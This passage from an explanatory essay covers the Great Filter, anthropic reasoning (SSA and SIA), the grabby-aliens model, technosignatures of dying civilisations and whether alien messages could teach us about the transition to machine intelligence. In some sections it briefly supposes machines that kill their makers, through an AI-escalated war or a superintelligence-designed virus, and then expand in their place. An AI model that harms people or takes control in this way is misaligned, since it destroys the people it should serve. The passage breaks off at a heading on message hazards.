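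(1 − r × m × s)<sup>M</sup>

They put M at perhaps 10<sup>22</sup>, so the product of the three chances must be tiny, but we can't tell from the silence which of them is small. Discovering life on another planet would be evidence that r is not small. To work out how that discovery would change the estimate of s, they needed a prior, a set of probabilities for r, m and s before any evidence, and they tried three.

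Under the first prior, each chance is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the other two. Finding simple life then lowers the expected value of s, as Bostrom argued, and finding a civilisation like ours lowers it much further. But this prior practically excludes very small chances. It gives a probability of only 10<sup>−50</sup> that r is below 10<sup>−50</sup>, although the first living thing might have depended on the random assembly of one long molecule, which could easily be that improbable.

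The second prior makes every power of ten down to 10<sup>−100</sup> equally likely. It gives the same result as the first prior for simple life, but more weakly. The result is again much stronger for a civilisation than for simple life.

For the third prior, Verendel and Häggström kept the powers of ten but assumed that r, m and s are all equal. They reasoned that some universes may be friendly to complexity at every level and others at none. Discovering life would then suggest that we live in a friendly universe, which would raise the expected value of s.

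The rise is less comforting than it sounds, because under this prior the silence is very bad news. If the three chances are equal and there are 10<sup>22</sup> planets, silence alone gives an expected s of about 1 in 5 billion, and discovering life raises it to about 1 in 40 million. Verendel and Häggström consider the third prior too extreme, though they show that a less rigid version has the same effect. They conclude that Bostrom's argument has some appeal but needs an assumption about how closely the steps are related. With so little data, the result still depends on the choice of prior, and they call any conclusion "highly tentative".

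### Reasoning from our own existence

Like Bostrom, Verendel and Häggström give no weight to the fact that life on Earth produced a civilisation, because they attribute it to a selection effect. They acknowledge that this is disputed, and that whether the fact should count as evidence depends on a choice between two rules.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues declined to use, also counts your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers like you. Imagine that a coin toss decides how many people wake up in numbered rooms. If it lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, 1,000 people wake up in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up, and later you see that you are in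 room 7. The two rules give these probabilities for tails:

| | Before you see the number | After you see that it is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | 50% | 1% |
| **SIA** | 99% | 50% |

Under SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, because somebody wakes up either way. But room 7 is one of ten rooms if the coin landed heads and one of a thousand if it landed tails, so seeing the number favours heads by 100 to 1. Under SIA, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people, and the room number then cancels that advantage.

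If we replace the room numbers with people's birth order, SSA leads to the doomsday argument. Being among the first humans is less surprising if few more will follow, so SSA favours a short future. SIA avoids this conclusion, which is a large part of its appeal. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

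SIA also has the strange consequence that if two theories of physics are otherwise equally good, but one predicts a trillion times as many people, we should be almost certain of that one before anyone has done an experiment. SSA avoids this but depends on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

### Grace's argument for a late filter

SIA cancels the doomsday argument, but Katja Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that it makes our prospects look worse when combined with the Great Filter. SIA favours worlds in which many civilisations reach our stage, because those worlds contain more observers like us. In such worlds the steps behind us must be fairly easy. But we see no other civilisations, so the steps ahead must be hard.

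In the small example, the argument lowers the probability that expansion is likely from 34% to about 1 in 91,000. Civilisations at our stage are 100,000 times as numerous if N is 1,000 as they are if N is 0.01, so weighting the cases by the number of such civilisations makes it almost certain that civilisations are common. An empty sky then leaves only the case in which expansion is unlikely.

Whether SSA gives a similar result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, the probability that expansion is likely stays at 34%. Suppose instead that it also includes the members of expanded civilisations, each of which eventually has a million times as many members as it had at our stage. Then about two people in a million live at our stage if expansion is likely, compared with one in a hundred if it is unlikely. Finding ourselves at this stage therefore lowers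 that probability to about 1 in 9,500.

Grace developed the argument in a 2010 thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, which also covers a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, that uses only the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. SIA and the third rule always imply that the risk of human extinction is greater than people would otherwise think, while SSA implies this only for some values of the model's parameters. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a blog post about the thesis, mainly argues that the three rules broadly agree that the filter ahead is larger than people would otherwise expect. Grace warns that at most one of the rules is correct.

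One early supporter of Grace's argument soon changed his mind. His *SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so SIA favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage now. Those worlds need a late filter only if many civilisations were also at our stage millions of years ago, early enough to have spread across the galaxy. If exploding stars had kept most planets lifeless until recently, thousands of civilisations could be building their first radios today, and none would have had time to spread. Grace's conclusion still holds if most worlds with many civilisations now also had many in the past. That is plausible, but support for it has to come from astronomy or from the prior.

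If space is infinite, it contains infinitely many observers like us however rare civilisations are, so counting them no longer favours one theory over another. Olson and Ord avoid this problem by counting observers in a given volume of space instead of in the whole universe.

### How simulations disturb the argument

Grace's argument also assumes that people who seem to be at our stage really are. A civilisation that had expanded across many galaxies might have enough computing power to simulate huge numbers of people in earlier times. If the simulated people were conscious and saw an empty sky, they would have the same evidence we do. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that someone who accepts SIA should then favour worlds in which civilisations do expand, because most people with our experiences would be in those worlds.

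Suppose that, in the small example, each expanding civilisation simulates a million civilisations at our stage, all under empty skies. The case in which civilisations are common and expansion is likely would then contain about 5,000 times as many observers like us as the other three cases combined. The silence no longer rules this case out, because our sky could be part of a simulation. The probability that expansion is likely therefore rises from almost zero under Grace's argument to above 99.9%.

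*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports a similar result from a much more detailed model, in which SIA no longer implies doom once simulated people are counted as observers. The numbers depend on whether anyone would run such simulations and whether the people in them would be conscious. But because SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its number of observers, even a small chance of vast numbers of simulated people is decisive, and anyone who accepts SIA cannot easily dismiss that chance.

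This doesn't restore much hope for us. If we are simulated, civilisations outside the simulation may often succeed, but ours may never leave its simulated planet. Simulating a civilisation that spreads to the stars would probably take far more computing power than simulating one that stays at home, so most simulations might stop before their civilisations spread. If we are not simulated, we can leave simulated people out of the count, and Grace's argument applies again.

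### What a survey of the sky would change

Olson and Ord combine SIA with a physical model of expansion between galaxies. In their model, self-copying spacecraft spread from galaxy to galaxy, and the region they occupy grows as a sphere at a constant speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage in a given volume, and s again the chance that one of them expands. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space today, as we do, is proportional to

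γ × e<sup>−γsv³K</sup>

K is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The first factor is the rate at which civilisations appear, and the second is the fraction of space that no expanding civilisation has yet occupied. A high γ means more civilisations but less empty space for them to appear in.

Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord treat every power of ten over a very wide range as equally likely. Adding up the contributions of all these values gives a total proportional to

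1/(s × v<sup>3</sup>)

SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of s by s, and that of each value of v by v<sup>3</sup>. Intuitively, rarer or slower expansion leaves more of the universe empty for people like us.

Under SIA, someone who starts out giving equal odds to s being 1% or 50% should end up 98% confident that it is 1%. The effect is stronger for speed. Someone who starts out giving equal odds to a top practical speed of 10% or 90% of the speed of light should end up 99.9% confident in the lower one, because it leaves room for 729 times as many civilisations like ours.

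What we find in the sky would then change the estimate of speed. If astronomers discovered one or more expanding civilisations, they could work out the speed from the shapes of the occupied regions. If they found none, the estimate would move back towards its starting point, because slow expansion should have been easy to see. How far it moved would depend on how good the search was. For the person undecided between the two speeds, a search that found nothing would have these effects:

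| Share of visible expanding civilisations that the search would detect | Probability that the top speed is the lower one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

A perfect search that found nothing would exactly cancel the effect of SIA on speed. Olson and Ord don't know what share of expanding civilisations existing observations would have revealed, so they leave open how much of this evidence astronomers already have.

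The estimate of s would be the same whether the survey found no expanding civilisations, one or several, because the prior for s would be divided by s in every case. This doesn't contradict the limit of 3/N, which applies when N is known. A survey measures how often expanding civilisations appear, which is γ × s. Because γ is so uncertain, a low result could mean that few civilisations reach our stage or that few of them expand, and under Olson and Ord's prior we couldn't tell which from the survey.

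In the model, only humanity's own expansion reverses the pessimism about s. On the day it began, which Olson and Ord call "E-Day", the estimate of s would return to its original value. But by then we would already have passed the dangers we wanted to know about.

They also argue that harmless causes, such as a preference for staying at home, can't fully explain the low value of s. If a civilisation must first survive until it has the technology and then choose to expand, s is the product of the chances of each, and SIA lowers both. They suggest testing the whole approach against another implication of SIA, that fast spacecraft will be surprisingly hard to build. At the time they wrote, the Breakthrough Starshot project aimed for 20% of the speed of light. If much higher speeds begin to look practical, either SIA or the model is flawed, and the prediction of greater risk to humanity is discredited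 too.

The claim that the chance of survival must fall leaves out machine successors. If machines can expand after destroying their makers, expansion does not require the makers to survive. Suppose 10% of surviving makers expand, but 90% of the machines that destroy their makers do. Then s is 10% in a world where all makers survive and 90% in a world where none do. Someone who initially thought these two worlds equally likely would, after dividing by s, be 90% confident that the makers survive. If the two expansion rates were reversed, they would be 90% confident that the makers die.

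### The expanding-civilisations model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times as long. By Carter's power law, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of completing six hard steps. Most civilisations should therefore arise on long-lived planets in the distant future. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans would be among roughly the first 10% to appear. If some stay habitable for trillions of years, we would be well within the first 1%.

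Hanson and colleagues explain our early date with a deadline. They define "grabby" civilisations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and last until another such civilisation displaces them. If these will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours can arise only before they do, even though the future appears empty. Our early date would then be normal.

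The model has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps, which they estimate from the Earth's history and which determines how steeply the birth rate of expanding civilisations rises. The second is the timescale, which they set from the present date by assuming that we are as likely as anyone to give rise to an expanding civilisation soon. They argue that the date is useful even if we never do, just as someone on an unfamiliar planet could estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump. The third is the speed of expansion, and the empty sky implies that it is high. If it were lower than about a third of the speed of light, we would probably see occupied regions much larger than the full Moon.

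With these inputs, expanding civilisations already occupy 40 to 50% of the universe, but only about one arises for every million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Expanding civilisations are so sparse in this model that we would expect none in the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* objects that one anywhere in the Local Group should have reached us already, but this has little force against the model for that reason.

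For humanity's prospects, the most important quantity is R, the number of quiet civilisations that arise for each one that expands. If we are typical, our own chance of giving rise to an expanding civilisation is 1/R, which is the same as s. The more quiet civilisations there have been, the lower this chance must be:

| For us to expect one other quiet civilisation | Our chance of expanding must be below about |
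|---|---|
| active at a time and place whose light reaches us now | 1 in 1,000 |
| at any time in the history of the Milky Way | 1 in 10,000 |
| active in the Milky Way now | 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume six hard steps and expansion near the speed of light. The first and third also assume that quiet civilisations last a million years on average, and a shorter average would make the required chance even lower. If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the limit for the history of the Milky Way loosens to about 1 in 1,250.

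The model doesn't estimate R, so it doesn't give our chances of expanding. It does imply that the better those chances are, the less likely we are to find anyone. A Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors gave a median R of about 2.5 for humanity, or a 40% chance of expanding. On that figure, the expected number of quiet civilisations in the whole history of the galaxy is about 1/4,000. Finding the ruins of a dead civilisation in the Milky Way might teach us something, but it would also be evidence that our own chance of expanding is very low. Anyone who accepts SIA should already lean towards that conclusion, because, as Hanson and colleagues note, the rule gives larger values of R proportionally more weight.

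Like s, R measures expansion rather than survival, so a high value would not by itself mean extinction, nor would a low one mean safety.

The model depends on our early date needing an explanation. Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that there were some hard steps, but Mills and colleagues have since published one. Without hard steps, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage. Many astronomers also doubt that planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, because flares may strip their atmospheres and one side may always face the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out only life that follows a path like the Earth's, and would matter much less on worlds covered by oceans. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* raises the milder possibility that planets around such stars support less life, or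 life that develops more slowly, which would make our date less unusual.

Our date is also surprising only if we expect to be typical of all the civilisations that will ever exist, which is SSA-style reasoning. Under SIA, a universe with a trillion later civilisations fits our evidence at least as well as one without them, provided that it contains at least as many civilisations like ours at the present date.

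Even if humanity's early arrival is surprising, a race to occupy the universe isn't the only possible explanation. Haussler (2016), in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, assumes the same long future but asks why we are at the stage of wondering whether we are alone. If most later species also went through this stage, it would be odd for us to be among the first. He infers that most probably won't, because they will learn of others through some form of interstellar communication before they are curious enough to ask. New civilisations keep arising in his future, whereas in Hanson's the expanding ones leave no empty space for them.

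## What traces other civilisations could leave, and which we would find

A civilisation could leave evidence of its technology, called a technosignature, without spreading between the stars. It might surround its star with solar collectors, fill its planet's air with industrial gases, or send a single probe that ended up on the Moon. To learn about the transition to machine intelligence, we would also want to know who was running the technology and what had become of its makers.

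### Heat, gases and artefacts

A Dyson sphere has to release the energy it captures from its star as heat. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025), it would have a temperature of 200 to 400 K (about −70 to 130°C) and glow most strongly in the infrared. Astronomers could tell from its brightness how much energy the sphere handles, but not whether its builders are alive. A sphere that machines maintain for their makers would look the same as one that machines took over after killing their makers. Dust around young stars and red giants glows in a similar way, so astronomers would be more confident that they had found a sphere if they also saw an oddly shaped object dim the star as it passed in front.

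A planet's atmosphere can reveal what its inhabitants burn, make and farm. Each gas absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so astronomers can identify it by the wavelengths missing from the planet's light. On Earth, burning fuel adds nitrogen dioxide, farming adds ammonia and nitrous oxide, and industry has added chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) points out that a mixture of CFCs could give a rough date, because some remain detectable for only about 10 years and others for up to 100,000. If the short-lived ones are present, factories are still making them, but if only the long-lived ones remain, the makers have died out or stopped producing them.

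We could learn far more from an artefact in the Solar System, because we could examine it directly. *Looking for Lurkers* (2019) describes the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell's proposal that advanced civilisations might station AI probes near planets with evolving life. A probe could make contact once the inhabitants had developed radio or space travel, and could answer questions without the centuries of delay that Sagan and von Hoerner expected.

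Ellery thinks that self-copying probes might have used the Moon as a manufacturing base. If they built nuclear reactors there, the reactors would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Asteroid mining would be harder to distinguish from natural processes. Ellery also suggests that, in return for the resources they took, the probes might have buried a gift on the Moon that only a species with enough technology could find. The gift is a guess about alien motives, but geologists could test for the reactor residue. The residue would show only that machines had been there, whereas a working probe or an archive could contain its makers' history.

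### What searches have found

In 2018 Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated how much of the possible range of radio signals astronomers had searched, allowing for direction, distance, frequency and several other properties. The share was about 6 parts in a billion billion, which they compared to a hot tub of water out of all the Earth's oceans. If that share had grown a thousandfold since then, it would be equivalent to about three Olympic swimming pools.

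Searches for large structures have covered much more, because infrared surveys of the whole sky include huge numbers of stars. Ellery reports that astronomers found no Dyson spheres in data from two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, and no galaxy in which spheres enclose every star. These results are stronger evidence against complete spheres than against partial ones, because a swarm that captured a thousandth of its star's light would be much harder to tell from a little dust.

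A few candidates have attracted attention:

- Tabby's star, 1,470 light-years away, dims irregularly by as much as 20%, and some astronomers wondered whether a partly built Dyson sphere was passing in front of it. Observations published in 2018 showed that its blue light dims more than its red. Fine dust would do this, while a solid structure would block all colours equally. Ellery still describes the cause as undetermined.
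- In 2024 a team led by Matías Suazo of Uppsala University examined about 5 million stars and found seven small red ones with more infrared light than the team could explain. Other astronomers soon found radio sources very close to three of them in the sky, which suggests that dusty galaxies far behind the stars produce the extra infrared. Nobody has shown that any of the seven is artificial.
- A radio signal that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, turned out in 2021 to be interference from human electronics.
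- In 1974 Duncan Lunan proposed that a Bracewell probe had caused the strangely delayed echoes of radio transmissions that people heard in the 1920s. *Looking for Lurkers* explains that the Earth's magnetic field can guide radio waves along paths that account for the delays better.

### How long the traces of a catastrophe last

Stevens and colleagues asked what we would see if a civilisation destroyed itself. They considered only disasters that are self-inflicted, technologically plausible and severe enough to end the whole civilisation. Their estimates of how long each trace would last are:

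| Cause | Main traces | Time for which we could detect them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A flash of gamma rays, glowing air, a damaged ozone layer and dust | Up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | Ethane and methane from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Runaway self-copying nanomachines ("grey goo") | Artificial dust and dunes | More than 1,000 years |
| Industrial pollution of the air | CFCs | 10 to 100,000 years |
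| Nuclear waste dumped into the star | Unusual elements in the star's light | More than 100,000 years, depending on the star |
| A chain of satellite collisions | A ring of debris around the planet | Less than 100,000 years |
| Destruction of the whole planet | A burst of radiation, then a disc of debris | Less than 100,000 years |

The longer times are rough. The paper's summary gives the times for the waste in the star and the ring of debris only as thousands of years.

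A nuclear war on another planet would be hard to see. Stevens and colleagues calculate that if all the world's nuclear weapons exploded together, the flash seen from eight times the Earth's distance from the Sun would look as bright as a relatively nearby gamma-ray burst does from Earth. For the flash to be visible from another star system, the weapons would have to release at least a billion times as much energy. The after-effects might be easier to detect. Radioactive fallout would make oxygen in the upper air glow green for several years, and nitrogen oxides from the blasts would damage the ozone layer. But dust would partly hide these signs, and the dust itself could also come from an asteroid impact, so astronomers would need to detect several signs in quick succession.

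The trace left by a deadly disease would depend on which species it killed. If it killed a population with the same total mass as humanity, the decaying bodies would release sulphur compounds that sunlight breaks down, partly into ethane, and the whole signal would fade within about a year. If it killed every animal on the planet, decay would continue for about 30 years. Surviving scavengers would weaken the signal by eating bodies before they decayed.

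Traces of grey goo would last longer because the machines themselves would remain on the surface until rain and rivers carried them into the sea, which would take several thousand years. A quarter of the planet's living matter could turn into grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The grains would cast shadows on one another, which would disappear when the light came from directly behind the observer. The planet would therefore brighten noticeably just before it passed behind its star, much as the Moon brightens by around 40% close to full.

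These durations largely determine how many ruins we could find. Garrett's birth rate is one civilisation per century. If every civilisation ended in a nuclear war whose traces lasted five years, there would be only a 5% chance that the galaxy contained a detectable ruin at any given time. If grey goo destroyed them all and each ruin remained recognisable for 1,000 years, there would be about ten.

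Even a detectable trace might not show that a civilisation had died. Of the seven causes, Stevens and colleagues treat only grey goo as unique to dead civilisations. A living civilisation can also test nuclear weapons, pollute its air or surround its planet with debris, as ours has done.

### Whether a death caused by AI would look different

AI is not among the seven causes, but Stevens and colleagues mention a technological singularity, in which machines rapidly transform a civilisation, as one reason a planet's pollution might stop. They describe this less as a death than as a change into something fundamentally different.

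If a machine killed its makers, from a distance we would see only the effects of the method it used. Garrett's two scenarios are a war that AI escalates and a virus that a superintelligence designs. The war would produce the same dust and glowing air as one that generals started, and the virus would leave ethane in the atmosphere for a year, just as a disease accidentally released from a laboratory would.

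If astronomers detected the gases of mass decay on a planet, and short-lived CFCs kept appearing there for decades afterwards, somebody or something would still be running the factories. It could be a machine successor, but it could also be a few million survivors or the winners of a biological war. Astronomers would see this sequence only if they were studying the planet during the one year when the bodies decayed. If Garrett's birth rate for civilisations were correct and every civilisation ended this way, such a year would occur somewhere in the galaxy about once a century.

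Someone who arrived later would find only the long-lasting traces. Machines don't eat, so a world of machines might lack the gases that farming produces, but the absence of those gases would not prove that machines lived there. A study of possible human futures found that people could also have heavy industry without farmland.

### Ten futures for the Earth

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) explores what the technosphere, the material part of human technology such as cities, farms and satellites, could be like in 1,000 years. For a more systematic approach than extending present trends, it describes the world at that time using three social factors (the economy, who holds power and how society is organised) and five technological ones, such as whether most technology is on Earth. The possible values of these factors give 5,760 combinations.

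They removed combinations that contradicted themselves. Rule by a single person, for example, doesn't fit with a society that has no hierarchy. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote descriptions of the combinations and arguments for and against their consistency, which the researchers checked and corrected before making the final judgements. After they had merged similar cases, ten scenarios remained. For each one they worked out how people would meet their basic needs, and from this what they would build and what pollution would result:

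| Scenario | Situation after 1,000 years | Industrial pollution on Earth (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | An autocrat rations scarce resources | 79 |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources in a damaged climate | 21 |
| Golden Age | Vital resources are abundant and power is widely shared | 3.4 |
| Living with the Land | People have given up high technology for simple tools | 0.04 |
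| Transhumanism | People have redesigned life on Earth and made Mars habitable | 0 |
| Sword of Damocles | A fragile system of nanotechnology keeps everyone alive | 210 |
| Restoration | People repair the planet with simple technology after a collapse | 0.5 |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule after an AI catastrophe, and society grows and collapses in turn | 7.8 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Sentient AI has left Earth and spread through the Solar System | 0 |
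| Out of Eden | Opponents of technology keep Earth pristine while its supporters live in space | 0 |

In the three scenarios with no pollution, the Earth's air is the same as it was before farming began. An alien astronomer who examined only the air would conclude that the planet had life but no technology. In the Transhumanism scenario, city lights 450 times as bright as today's might reveal the technology. In the other two, the astronomer would have to look elsewhere in the Solar System, for instance at Mars, where technology covers most or all of the surface.

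A follow-up paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025), tested what future human telescopes would find if the ten scenarios were planets around other stars. Present telescopes can study the air of potentially habitable planets only around small red stars. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, due in the 2040s, should extend this to stars like the Sun, and is meant to photograph at least 25 potentially habitable planets. It could detect raised levels of carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together in up to eight of the ten scenarios. The signal would often be weak, because only seven scenarios have industrial pollutants in Earth's air, and two of those have less nitrogen dioxide than today.

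A proposed infrared telescope could find CFCs in four scenarios, and radio telescopes could pick up deliberate transmissions in two. None of these instruments would detect the civilisations in the Deus Ex Machina and Out of Eden scenarios. We could find those with a telescope that used the Sun's gravity as a lens to map the surfaces of distant planets, or by sending a probe.

Deus Ex Machina, Ouroboros and the scenarios with heavy industry are the most relevant to machine transitions. Of the ten, only Deus Ex Machina has rapid growth and parts of a Dyson sphere. In it, humans live comfortably on an unspoilt Earth with a few technological gifts that the AI left behind. But if the AI had killed everyone before it left, and the air had then slowly returned to its natural state, an observer would see the same machines and green planet. The catastrophe in Ouroboros would be just as hard to identify,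 because its pollution lies between the levels in Golden Age and Wild West, neither of which had an AI catastrophe. In Big Brother is Watching and Sword of Damocles, people make all their food in cities, so an industrial planet without gases from farming may still be home to the civilisation that built its industry.

The ten scenarios can't show how common any of these outcomes is. Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn against treating the share of scenarios with some feature as a probability. They also assumed that humans would survive, although they acknowledge that remains of extinct civilisations could be the most prominent technosignatures in the galaxy.

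### Why we would probably find an older civilisation

Long-lived civilisations are easier to find because they are around for longer. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares this to an old forest. Trees that live for over 1,000 years might be only 1% of the trees that sprout there, but 10% of those standing when a visitor arrives. Similarly, if 99 civilisations in 100 last 1,000 years and the other lasts a million, about 91% of those that exist at any moment are long-lived.

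Their model assumes that a civilisation has the same chance of ending in any year, however old it is, and that our chance of detecting it is proportional to how long it lasts. The average lifetime of the civilisations we detect is then twice the average for all civilisations. Nobody knows that overall average, so Kipping and colleagues considered every value up to some maximum. They found that a detected civilisation is more likely than not to be older than ours if the maximum is more than about 2.7 times our own age. If humanity has been detectable for 100 years, the maximum has to be more than about 270 years.

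An older civilisation is more likely to be past its transition to machine intelligence, so we may have a better chance of learning from it. But it might consist only of machines. The model includes any intelligence that produces detectable technology, artificial or not, and excludes the ruins of extinct civilisations because nobody there could talk to us.

The result would reverse if civilisations became so much harder to detect with age that long-lived ones were less likely ever to be found than short-lived ones. Kipping and colleagues doubt that this happens, because they think hiding would take deliberate effort and a lot of resources. The ten scenarios weaken that argument, because in three of them people clean up the Earth's air for their own benefit and erase its main sign of industry without trying to hide.

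### Why the first detection may be conspicuous

Kipping (2025) later argued in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* that brightness could matter more than lifetime. He notes that the first things astronomers discover are often unusual. They found the first confirmed planets outside the Solar System around a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 orbit pulsars. Fewer than 1% of all stars are giants, but giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye because they are bright enough to see from much further away.

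He therefore expects the first civilisation we detect to be unusually "loud", and perhaps in a brief, unstable or final phase. The name comes from the Greek word for "last". Suppose a fraction f of civilisations go through a loud phase, which takes up a fraction t of their lives. If their brightness is L<sub>loud</sub> during this phase and other civilisations have a brightness of L<sub>quiet</sub>, the number of detectable loud civilisations for each quiet one is about

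f × t × (L<sub>loud</sub>/L<sub>quiet</sub>)<sup>3/2</sup>

The power is 3/2 because a source four times as bright is visible from twice as far away, and so from eight times the volume of space. Even if only one civilisation in a million is loud at any moment, most of those we detect will be loud if the loud ones are more than 10,000 times as bright as the rest.

Kipping also calculates how much energy this would take. If every civilisation is loud for a millionth of its life, or about four days in 10,000 years, then in that time it has to release at least 1% of all the energy it will ever use. If only one civilisation in 100 has such a phase, the figure rises to about 22%.

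His example of the brightest thing we could do is a global nuclear war, but that falls far short of 1%. Based on Stevens and colleagues' estimate of the world's arsenals, all the weapons together contain about as much energy as we use in two weeks at the present rate of 20 trillion watts. That is about four millionths of what we would use in 10,000 years at the same rate. A war could still stand out in gamma rays, which a quiet civilisation hardly produces, but the flash would be too faint to see from another star. Loud endings can dominate the first discoveries only if other civilisations have far more destructive power than we do, or are loud in some other way.

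The two arguments therefore depend on how long a civilisation's traces last and how far away we can see them. If survivors remain detectable for 100,000 years and failures for only ten years, failures would have to be about 460 times as bright as survivors for us to find equal numbers of each. Failures might also be much more numerous. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite a suggestion by Balbi and Grimaldi that if short-lived emissions greatly outnumber long-lived ones, the first we detect will probably be short-lived.

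### How a biased sample could mislead us

Suppose half of all civilisations fail, and failures are a hundredth as detectable as survivors, for example because their ruins are as bright but remain detectable for 1,000 years rather than 100,000. We would then find about one failure for every 100 survivors, so about 99% of our sample would have survived. If we didn't correct for this, we would estimate the risk of failure at about 1% instead of 50%.

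If failures were instead 100 times as detectable as survivors, because they ended in a bright enough explosion, only 1% of the sample would be survivors. The table shows both kinds of bias for several true survival rates:

| True survival rate | Survivors in the sample if failures are a hundredth as detectable | Survivors in the sample if failures are 100 times as detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | 50% |
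| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.01% |

A sample split equally between survivors and failures could therefore come from a galaxy where 99% survive or from one where 1% do. We could correct for the bias if we knew how detectable each kind was. But detectability depends on what usually kills civilisations and how survivors live, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the sample.

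### What one message would prove

A single message would prove that a civilisation can live through technological adolescence, as Sagan claimed, only if the senders had already been through it. Humans sent a radio message towards a star cluster in 1974, before any machine could outthink them, so anyone who receives it will not learn from it whether we survived the transition to machine intelligence. Kipping and colleagues give a reason to expect the sender to be a civilisation older than ours, but a machine successor could also have sent the message long after its makers had died.

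If the message did come from living makers who had been through the transition, it would rule out a survival rate of zero, but we might learn very little from it about the actual rate. Suppose a million civilisations in the galaxy have reached our stage, and each one that survives has a one in 1,000 chance of sending a message that we receive. We would expect 500 messages if half of them survive and ten if only 1% do. At least one message is almost certain to arrive in either case, so receiving the first would barely help us decide between the two rates.

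In a galaxy where only ten civilisations had reached our stage, we would be about 50 times as likely to receive a message if half of them survived as if 1% did, so a message would be strong evidence for the higher survival rate. To know how many civilisations had reached our stage, we would also have to count the ones that failed, and their traces may have lasted only a few years.

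## Whether a message or a reconstructed history could be trusted and used

A message could do more than prove that its senders exist. They might describe how machines overtook them and what they did about it. For such an account to help us, five things would have to be true:

- The account arrives before we have made the decisions it could inform.
- We can understand it.
- The senders are honest, and we can read the account safely.
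- They know what really saved them.
- The same thing would save us, despite the differences between their species and ours.

### Signal delay

A question sent today to a civilisation 500 light-years away could not get a reply before about 3026. Forecasts made in 2026 for artificial general intelligence range from the late 2020s to around 2050. A reply by 2050 would have to come from within 12 light-years, where there are only about 20 star systems. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, calls a radio request for help "only a gesture of despair" unless aliens are already hiding in the Solar System. He thinks that advice on avoiding extinction might instead reach us in a message that someone has already sent.

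A broadcast from 500 light-years away that arrives by 2050 must have left by 1550, before anyone on Earth had a telescope. Its senders could not have known what stage we would be at, so they would have had to write for any species that might be listening. They would probably also have needed to transmit for a very long time. If a civilisation transmits for 1,000 years at a random point in a period of 10 million years, the chance that its signal passes the Earth between now and 2050 is only about 1 in 10,000.

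Distance is less of a problem for a broadcast than for a conversation. Turchin imagines a civilisation that turns its home galaxy into a screen, with stars as the pixels. He estimates that the picture could hold about a gigabyte and be visible from half the universe. Anything we learned from a galaxy a billion light-years away would be at least a billion years old, but a lesson about how machines behave might not go out of date.

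### Whether we could understand it

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) reports a test of whether a reader could decode a message without help. Busch wrote a message of 75 kilobits, about as much data as 1,500 words of English, and gave Reddick only the encoded data, which she deciphered accurately. But both were scientists at Californian universities, so they had learned much the same physics and mathematics.

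*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) describes a larger test, in which scientists and members of the public tried to decode a pretend message together. It points out that a realistic test would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently, so a truly blind test is impossible.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers treated the message that humans sent in 1974 as an unknown signal. Without prior knowledge of its contents, they worked out that it was a two-dimensional picture. Working out what a picture means is harder. A drawing of an atom refers to something that exists on every planet, but the senders' agreements and organisations may have no equivalent here, and they might need to refer to these to explain how they kept control of their machines. A computer program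 would be easier to convey, because we could run it and see what it did, but it would also be the most dangerous thing a message could contain.

### Message hazards

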